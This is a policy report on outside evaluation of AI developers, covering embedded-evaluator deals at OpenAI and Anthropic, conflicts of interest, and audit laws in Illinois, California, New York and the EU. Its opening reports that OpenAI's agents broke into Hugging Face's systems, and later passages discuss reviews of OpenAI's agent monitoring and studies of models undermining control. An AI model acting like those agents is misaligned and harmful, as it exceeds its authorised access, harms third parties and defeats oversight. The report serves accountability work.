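METR worked with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, to investigate how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Reuters reports that their researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. They noticed gaps in the transcripts of what the agents had done and told OpenAI, but did not receive a more complete set until the last visit.

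OpenAI held the evidence, so the inquiry depended on the researchers noticing what was missing. A company may need time to collect records after a large incident, so the gaps are not proof that OpenAI was hiding anything. But if the researchers had left after the planned two days, they would have worked from less complete records.

Three researchers did the work on site over six days, so they had at most 18 person-days. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they acknowledged in their report that these agents had much worse judgement than people. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote in a public post that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, quoted the post.

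OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They say nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They also say that they did not want to deter developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A harsh report could therefore have affected inquiries at companies uninvolved in the attack.

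At about the same time, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its own agents. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the work lasted from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff.

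The researchers found several vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose its redactions. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's claim.

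### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A few days later, OpenAI said the evaluators should have "editorial independence".

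An employee can see how a model develops over months, while an outside tester may see only the finished version. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argued that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo concluded that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's.

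Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, and Anthropic will pay for it directly. Since December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group that encourages companies to adopt Anthropic's AI tools, so a damaging report about Claude from Faculty could hurt Accenture's sales. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not address this potential conflict. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

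Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict at Enron. The studies that found little harm from consulting fees offer little reassurance about AI evaluators, which still lack even agreed standards, whereas company auditors face lawsuits and public inspection. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical. In October, the companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

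The same Reuters article describes talks over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October, despite their pledges. By 8 October, Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have changed, according to one of them.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it had told evaluators it had already worked with that they controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

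In its answer, Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. New firms have the most to gain from a second contract, so they may be the least willing to challenge Anthropic's edits. Anthropic does have reason to be cautious, though, because it hasn't yet seen how a new firm handles its secrets.

The companies feared that embedded staff might take secrets to rivals. One proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But this could make a small evaluator depend on a single company, as an accounting firm does when one client provides most of its fees. Another proposal would have company employees watch the evaluators work. Someone familiar with past evaluations told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can also be what shows how risky a model is.

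In October 2026, Anthropic also gave six researchers from the nonprofit METR employee-level access, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that six people could not audit a leading AI developer. Anthropic had compared them to bank examiners, but Krell pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. His objection is mainly about coverage, since six researchers could establish that something had gone wrong but would find it hard to rule out problems. John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomed the decision as the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

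On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. NPR writes that it caused concern about how close leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and that some people in the field called for new regulation. The reaction is some evidence that METR could publish findings awkward for Anthropic, but it cannot show whether METR left anything out.

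### The dismissals at OpenAI

By mid-November, OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety. They later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise to admit embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that Altman's pledge had been "just an awkward overpromise" and that the company wanted to abandon it quietly.

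OpenAI, by contrast, told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. NPR does not report why OpenAI dismissed the three, or any evidence that it did so because of their views on evaluators. Korbak's criticism of the programme deserves weight because he knew the earlier inquiry from the inside, although he may also resent the company for dismissing him. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators lost a contact who knew that inquiry, and other staff may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders.

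### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo will send six people to work inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to undermine the methods developers use to align and control them. Apollo can look at training data, code, unreleased checkpoints and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. This is much more access than METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol.

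The access still falls short of an employee's. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or reveal intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold information just because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If an employee OpenAI has not chosen approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

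A separate rule covers what employees tell Apollo. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish this information unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can report this if OpenAI confirms it or if Apollo finds the gap in the records itself. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

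This rule stops an employee's mistaken remark from becoming a published finding, and it puts OpenAI on record when it confirms what an employee said. But asking OpenAI for confirmation might reveal who talked. An engineer who saw a serious problem and expected OpenAI to identify them would have a good reason to keep quiet.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo calls such rights "meta-transparency". They are a clear improvement on the 2025 contract excerpts, which made even the terms of the agreement confidential, but readers may still get a serious conclusion with little of the evidence for it.

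Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan for Transluce staff to spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. It says their access is not "employee-level" or "employee-like". OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests, OpenAI's refusals and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

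Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement prevents it from publishing results about such models. This is a serious limit, because Apollo had argued in September that some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, often long before release. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access or redactions. If Transluce found something alarming in an internal model, the public would have to rely on the committee to act.

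METR's part of the programme covers misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October. OpenAI had also reached a preliminary agreement with METR on another assessment of its monitoring.

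Goodfire's work is harder to call independent verification. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for the work is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the prospect of a later sale could still make it reluctant to offend OpenAI.

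At best, the programme partly fulfils Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have real permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees sometimes write things to each other that they would not put in a document for an evaluator. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

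Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with choosing good evaluators and valuable questions without being forced to. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz accepts that the programme may meet those commitments, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge.

Apollo accepted less access in November than it had called necessary in September, and it describes the pilot as a first step towards broader rights. Like the charities in North Korea, an evaluator that refuses poor terms may lose its access while another takes its place. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

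### The arrangements by channel of dependence

The table compares five of these arrangements. Faculty's terms were still incomplete in October 2026.

| Channel | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face inquiry | Faculty at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | OpenAI admitted METR | Four companies agreed to take part | OpenAI admitted the researchers | Anthropic chose the firm | OpenAI chose Transluce and approves its staff |
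| Pay | None | None | METR takes none | Anthropic pays | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Access and notice | Model through an API | Internal models and written information | Six days over three visits | Employee-like, according to Anthropic | Six weeks with selected models and tests |
| Custody | OpenAI ran the model and supplied some scores | Companies supplied internal information | OpenAI supplied the transcripts | Not settled | OpenAI supplies devices and records |
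| Publication | OpenAI had to approve the report | Companies approved non-public facts only | OpenAI redacted the report | Not settled | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and results on internal models stay private |
| Later reward or punishment | Future access | Future access, with a silent exit for companies | Risk of deterring future invitations | Parent's business with Anthropic | A broader assessment planned for 2027 |

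Evaluators have mostly avoided direct payment from developers, the most visible channel of influence. This probably matters less than it would for a commercial auditor, because these nonprofits most need access to unreleased models. In a report cited by NPR, METR acknowledges that its work with non-public models and its free use of AI products encourage it to stay on cordial terms with the companies.

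The terms on publication have improved the most. In June, OpenAI had the power to approve a whole report, but by November it had only the right to request redactions, at least for Apollo and Transluce. Both can explain how the redactions affect their conclusions, which makes it harder for OpenAI to suppress a finding without readers knowing that something is missing.

The prospect of future access is as strong an influence as before. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but have not finalised the details. Transluce will therefore write its report on OpenAI while it still needs OpenAI to agree to broader access. In the theory of collusion, what an evaluator gives up by reporting honestly includes future business, and an evaluator that works for free can still lose future access.

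### Government institutes and evaluations without the developer

A government institute needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model unless the law gives it a right to do so, even though it does not need money from developers or private donors. OpenAI describes its work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as a "voluntary collaboration". CAISI found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems, and the company says it fixed them within one business day.

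Voluntary access works well for finding security flaws, because OpenAI and CAISI both want to keep attackers out. OpenAI would have less reason to welcome a finding that it had broken its own safety framework. CAISI's success with security flaws is therefore weak evidence that voluntary access would survive a dispute over compliance.

Government evaluators can sometimes get more access than ordinary customers. According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its cyber classifiers, the filters that detect risky requests about hacking. This let the institute measure what the underlying model could do. When such access is voluntary, the developer can refuse it for the next model.

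Evaluators can avoid this problem by testing models without the developer's help. METR lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models, from March 2023 to September 2026, and it produced 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three, produced without company involvement, covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese model families whose weights anyone could download. No developer could withdraw access to those models, but METR could not see how the companies had trained them or used them internally.

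### Evaluators' funders and staff

Some critics doubt that the evaluators would be independent even if developers gave them unlimited access. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group behind AEF-1, share staff and funders with the AI industry. Wealthy investors in AI companies also finance charities that fund evaluators, and people move between all three.

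Many of the charities he means belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has put much of it into AI safety. One of his examples is the head of the evaluator Guidelight, who previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for a charity in the movement. Another is a METR board member who used to be a founding adviser to Transluce.

Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspected oil companies. He also cites METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details, and he thinks many would.

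He expects critics to reply that some of the investors have moved their stakes in AI companies into charitable vehicles, and that former employees of these companies have sold their shares or become critics of the industry. He answers that neither changes the overall structure, and that the public also has to see evaluators as independent. METR could also point out that it refuses payment from AI companies and their employees, but that rule does not obviously cover money from a charity whose donor has invested in an AI company.

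These ties are a reason for concern, but they do not show that any finding was wrong. Bak-Coleman does not compare reports by evaluators with such ties to reports by evaluators without them. He also says he used AI extensively to build his chart of the connections, and asks readers to point out errors.

The direction of any bias is also unclear. An investor in an AI company might prefer a reassuring report, while a charity that exists to prevent AI disasters might find an alarming one more useful. A former OpenAI employee could be loyal to old colleagues or angry with them. Excluding everyone with such connections could cause the shortage of qualified auditors that Brundage and colleagues feared.

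Agreement among METR, Apollo and Transluce could also be less convincing if shared funders and staff lead all three to worry about the same risks and miss the same faults.

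## Laws, bills and the White House accord

AI developers mostly admit outside evaluators voluntarily, on terms they help set. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) finds no equivalent duty in California or New York law. California has written rules for auditors but does not require any company to hire one.

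| Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines for developers of general-purpose models possible since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | A voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, takes effect in January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
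| California SB 813 | Enacted, with criteria for verifiers due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted, with compulsory registration of auditors from January 2029 |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, released in June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, still in committee in September 2026 |
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement, signed on 29 September 2026 |

The next table puts the same questions to the enacted laws and the EU's code.

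| Question | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must an outsider check? | Usually, for the riskiest models, if the developer has signed the Code | No | No | Yes, every year |
| Who appoints and pays? | The developer | The developer, if it wants a check | The developer, if it wants a check | The developer |
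| Which conflicts rule a verifier out? | The Code asks for independent evaluators | No rules | Ties likely to impair independence, checking one's own work, fees that depend on the result | A financial interest in the other party, fees that depend on the result |
| What may the verifier see? | Enough to test the model | Whatever the developer allows | No right of access, but the auditor must report gaps | Everything reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules |
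| Who receives the report? | The EU's AI Office, through the developer | Nobody has a right to it | The developer | The developer, then the state and the public in redacted form |
| What follows a false report? | Fines for a developer that gives misleading information | Fines for a developer that misleads the public | The auditor can lose its registration or official status | Fines for the developer, but none for the auditor |

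### Disclosure laws in California and New York

The Midas Project based its complaint about OpenAI's coding model on SB 53. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, describes the law as very similar to the New York and Illinois laws, apart from the Illinois audits. All three laws require developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Developers must also publish transparency reports and send state officials their assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of serious incidents.

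California and New York require a developer only to describe how it uses outside evaluators. Schwab's *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* points out that a developer can satisfy the New York law equally well with rigorous evaluators or "tick-box consultants". New York also has no right to the evaluators' findings. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates pushed for mandatory audits, but that neither state's law includes them.

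Both states can punish a developer for a false claim about its compliance. Without an audit, they can only find out that a claim is false from an incident, a whistleblower or their own investigation. California's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information suggests that such investigations can be slow.

### Annual audits in Illinois

SB 315 passed the Illinois House by 110 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026. Its audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

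The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lets the auditor see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read this material on company premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. METR and Redwood accepted similar restrictions when they examined OpenAI's monitoring. These restrictions protect secrets but make it harder for a second auditor to retrace the first one's work.

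The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, describe its own methods and the information it reviewed, and disclose its conflicts of interest. Readers should learn much more from such a report than from the declaration that the Brumadinho dam was "stable".

However, the report goes to the developer first, whereas auditors in Gujarat reported directly to the regulator as well as to the plant. The Illinois developer can redact trade secrets and material that affects security. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish the redacted version and send it to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It can also redact any copy that officials request, so the regulator may see no more than the public does. The developer must at least keep the original and, as far as secrecy allows, describe and justify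 its redactions.

The conflict-of-interest rule only bars the developer and the auditor from having a "financial interest" in each other. This would cover shares, but it might not cover a consulting contract or a joint sales business such as the one between Anthropic and Accenture. The wording might also have allowed Arthur Andersen's consulting work for Enron.

A developer that skips the audit, makes misleading statements or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue. SB 315 sets no penalty for an auditor that signs a false report, though the auditor could still lose its reputation or face a fraud claim under other laws.

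Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, as Wilson Sonsini notes, so a customer who relied on a false audit could not sue under it. The state does gain one source of evidence that the developer does not control. Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents can report violations to the Attorney General, and the developer may not punish them for it.

### California's rules for auditors

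California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. From 2029, AB 1405 will allow only auditors on a public register to sell audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state AI law.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has stricter conflict rules than the Illinois law. An auditor must turn down a client if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. It can't audit its own work or assign anyone who had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit during the previous 12 months. Accenture's business with Anthropic could well break the rule on relationships, though an ordinary audit fee from the client does not.

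An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job only while they work on the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the client could therefore sign a favourable report and apply as soon as the audit ends.

An auditor can join the register with little proof of skill. It supplies its business details, any certifications, a short description of its services and its standard operating procedure. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem. The auditor gives its report to the client, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it. The report must list material gaps in the evidence or access, which would help a regulator or investor who obtained it.

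SB 813 creates a more selective status, the *independent verification organisation* (IVO), for auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state must consider whether an applicant is free from the assessed party's control. An IVO can still accept a market-rate fee from that party if the fee does not depend on the result. No company has to hire an IVO. If an AI system later harms someone, a court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

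Early drafts offered developers more legal protection. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that one draft would have made certification a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. Lawmakers dropped both provisions. Either would have made certification more valuable to developers, giving them more reason to look for a lenient verifier.

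### External evaluation in the EU

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. It does not require them to use outside evaluators. But a developer that signs the Code of Practice agrees to have independent external evaluators test such a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

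The exception for a failed search could reward a developer for offering terms that good evaluators would refuse. The Code limits this risk because developers are expected to search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. If they find nobody suitable, they must also account for the extra uncertainty.

Under Article 92, the European Commission, unlike Illinois officials, can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access. The regulator would then choose the verifier. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, 3% is $300 million, 100 times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation.

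These powers will deter developers only if developers expect the Commission to use them. Before 1991 the IAEA could request special inspections of undeclared sites, but it never used that power to look for hidden nuclear work.

### The federal proposals

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. Under the draft, the government's CAISI would license IVOs, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that large developers would have to retain one. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds that the audits would happen twice a year and that the draft would shield IVOs from liability. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would also restrict state AI laws for three years.

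The liability shield could weaken the audits by giving verifiers less reason to refuse to issue a false report. DeFond and colleagues suggested that lawsuits are one reason accounting firms may resist pressure from clients. But few firms may enter the market if one mistaken pass could expose them to claims for a billion-dollar disaster. A shield limited to honest mistakes would address that fear and still leave verifiers liable for deliberate falsehoods.

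On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers one part of the draft, the oversight of advanced models. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits. *FRONTIER Act*, a summary by the legislative tracker PolicyRisk, says that the bill includes licensed verifiers and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the bill a mixed verdict in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

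The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, among others, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending there in early September. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* had already reported that many observers doubted the wider draft would get out of committee. If Congress passes a law with equivalent audits and incident reporting, Illinois can accept compliance with it in place of its own requirements.

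### Retained auditors and licensed auditors

Illinois lets a developer hire any firm that meets the Act's general conditions on competence and independence. Under a licensing system, the developer chooses among firms that a government body has already approved. Licensing can keep out incompetent firms. It also gives the government a stronger threat than a fine, since a firm that loses its licence loses all its clients at once.

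But a licence does not change who chooses the auditor. New York's emissions stations were all licensed, and their pass rates still rose when competitors opened nearby. Gujarat made audit teams renew their certificates every two years, and the teams still reported most violating readings as compliant.

Suppose licensing halves the chance that an honest verifier mistakenly passes an unsafe company, from 10% to 5%. If the company can approach five licensed verifiers that make independent mistakes, and hide any failures, it has about a 23% chance of getting at least one pass. With one unlicensed verifier that it could not replace, the chance would be 10%.

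A developer could ask several audit firms how they would interpret an ambiguous rule and hire the most accommodating one. This would be easier than commissioning five full audits of its safety framework, which it is unlikely to do because each would take months and expose its secrets. It could also dismiss an auditor that seemed likely to deliver a bad report. SB 315 does not require the developer to disclose which firms it approached or why it changed auditors. The American rules for company accounts at least require a company to disclose a change of auditor.

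Licensing could stop auditor shopping if the licensing body also assigned the auditors, or made developers disclose every auditor they approached or dismissed. The body could also revoke licences after backchecks. Most of the effect would come from these rules rather than from licensing itself, and a government could apply them to unlicensed auditors too.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed

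Both companies published proposals for outside checks in mid-2026. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares the proposals, but Fathom is not neutral, because it campaigns for licensed verifiers. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source.

According to Fathom, Anthropic's framework concludes that "self-assessment is not enough" and calls for licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. Anthropic would have CAISI set the safety outcomes that models must meet, and would let the government block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers could hire their own auditors, CAISI would set the audit method but not the required level of safety, and the government could advise against a release but not block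 it.

Fathom ranks OpenAI's proposal as the weakest on separating developers from verifiers. The ranking reflects Fathom's preference for licensing, but the difference over funding matters regardless of one's view on licences. If developers paid into a common pool and somebody else hired the evaluators, no developer could directly reward a lenient evaluator. Anthropic's practice is still far from its proposal, since it chose Accenture itself and will pay it directly. No pool exists yet, so this is not necessarily hypocritical, but the proposal is no evidence that Accenture is independent of Anthropic.

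OpenAI also argues, and Fathom agrees, that testing a model alone can miss what it could do in use, because its abilities depend partly on the tools, memory and computing budget around it. An auditor that only reads a developer's records would miss this too. Fathom wants IVOs to test the models themselves and writes that the federal draft requires this. Cybersecurity Dive describes the IVOs' task under the draft more narrowly, as auditing compliance with the transparency rules.

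Some states are studying or testing verification before requiring it. Fathom reports that Virginia ordered a study of IVOs in April 2026 and that Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May. Fathom would require verification for catastrophic risks and leave it voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. It concedes that a competitive market of verifiers fits the voluntary part better. This is sensible, because competition among verifiers is most dangerous when a company must pass verification to stay in business.

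### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. It is voluntary, so the government can't fine a company for breaking it.

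A commitment to have an external auditor does not rule out most of the ways the auditor can depend on the company. The company could choose, pay and replace the auditor, and decide what the auditor saw and published. OpenAI's November agreements may satisfy the accord, as Mowshowitz accepts, even though OpenAI chose the evaluators.

The accord could still be useful if it gets companies used to outside auditors before the law requires them. A company that broke a public promise to the president might also face political consequences, but only if the president wanted to impose them, and an external auditor cannot make him do so.

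### The case against mandatory audits

Opponents of mandatory audits object to the cost. The California Legislature's *AB 1405* quotes an objection that agencies might have to coordinate their responsibilities and spend more on putting the law into effect. Fees are unlikely to be the main burden for developers. If an Illinois audit cost $2 million, a company at the $500 million revenue threshold would spend 0.4% of its annual revenue on it, and smaller companies are exempt. Staff time and security risks could matter more, because each outsider who sees unreleased models might leak or lose the information.

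Duplicate audits would add to these costs and might not add much information. Illinois's willingness to accept equivalent federal audits would help avoid this duplication, as would SB 813's instruction to reuse existing reports where practicable.

The objection about immature standards is harder to answer. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told a legislative committee that AB 1405 was "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards and ways to judge auditors' quality. She warned that a register would encourage inconsistent audits and create distrust. The greater danger may be that customers trust a poor auditor because the register makes it look official. California will publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement, but customers may not read it.

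Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, told the same committee that businesses could not work without audited accounts. But company auditors have detailed accounting rules and can check a balance sheet against bank records. Illinois tells AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but they do not yet have an agreed way to judge whether a developer has tested a model thoroughly enough, so two competent auditors could interpret the Preparedness Framework as differently as OpenAI and the Midas Project did.

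Waiting for mature standards has a drawback, because few firms will invest in methods and staff without clients. Illinois has tried to address this by setting a date, which MultiState notes gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise. Voluntary audit standards could fill part of the gap by then. If they don't, the early reports will be more useful for their descriptions of what developers did than for their verdicts.

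Mandatory audits could also weaken the frameworks they check. A developer that expects a fine for breaking its own rules has a reason to write rules that are hard to break. If it promises to have outsiders test every new model for at least 20 days before release, an auditor could find a breach by checking the dates. But an auditor would struggle to find a breach if the developer promises only to use outside evaluators "as appropriate", a phrase that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both used.

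Schwab makes this criticism of the RAISE Act, which penalises developers for breaking their frameworks but requires no audit. She still thinks states should pursue outside checks. Accredited assessors would repeat the developer's tests, attack its safeguards, and judge whether the framework is adequate and whether the developer follows it. She admits that adequacy is the hardest to assess because no authoritative standard exists.

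Illinois limits the problem more modestly. A framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets its danger thresholds and manages risks from internal use. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. The developer can still replace a strict rule with a vague one, but journalists and rival companies can compare the two versions without waiting for the auditor.

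## Designs for independent verification of AI developers

From 2028, Illinois will require audits but let the developer choose and pay the auditor. Evaluators, researchers and an industry body have published proposals for outside checks, which differ on what outsiders should check, how much they should see and who should pay them.

### The evaluators' terms

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) in September 2026, a few days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluation organisations, which could gain work if companies accept the letter's terms.

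The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no pay that depends on their findings. Companies could ask for redactions only within a fixed period, and only to protect things like trade secrets, privacy and security. Evaluators would have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, except to customers' data, and could speak to its board directly. Companies would also bring in several organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

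The letter also calls for funding that continues after an unflattering report, but does not say who should provide it. Without such funding, a developer that paid an evaluator a flat fee could still drop the evaluator after a report it disliked.

The letter cites a more detailed standard, AEF-1, as an example of the terms it wants. The forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published the standard on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Evaluators fill in a checklist about their access, independence and conflicts of interest. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have used the standard.

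In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds several gaps in the checklist. The checklist covers whether any evaluator works for the developer at the time of the evaluation, but not whether one has recently left or hopes to join. During METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job there, and the answer on the checklist was still "No". Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, but the checklist did not require METR to mention them. Scientific journals commonly ask about past interests too, and *PNAS*, for example, asks about the previous 48 months.

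AEF-1 also bars the developer from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar the developer's competitors from doing so. In 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which is working inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under the standard but could continue the work. A small stake does not amount to control, and Bak-Coleman does not claim that it does. He also objects that donors to evaluators can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A few more questions on the disclosure form would easily close these gaps. The influence of future access is harder to remove, because disclosure does not guarantee that a developer will invite an evaluator back.

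### What outsiders would check

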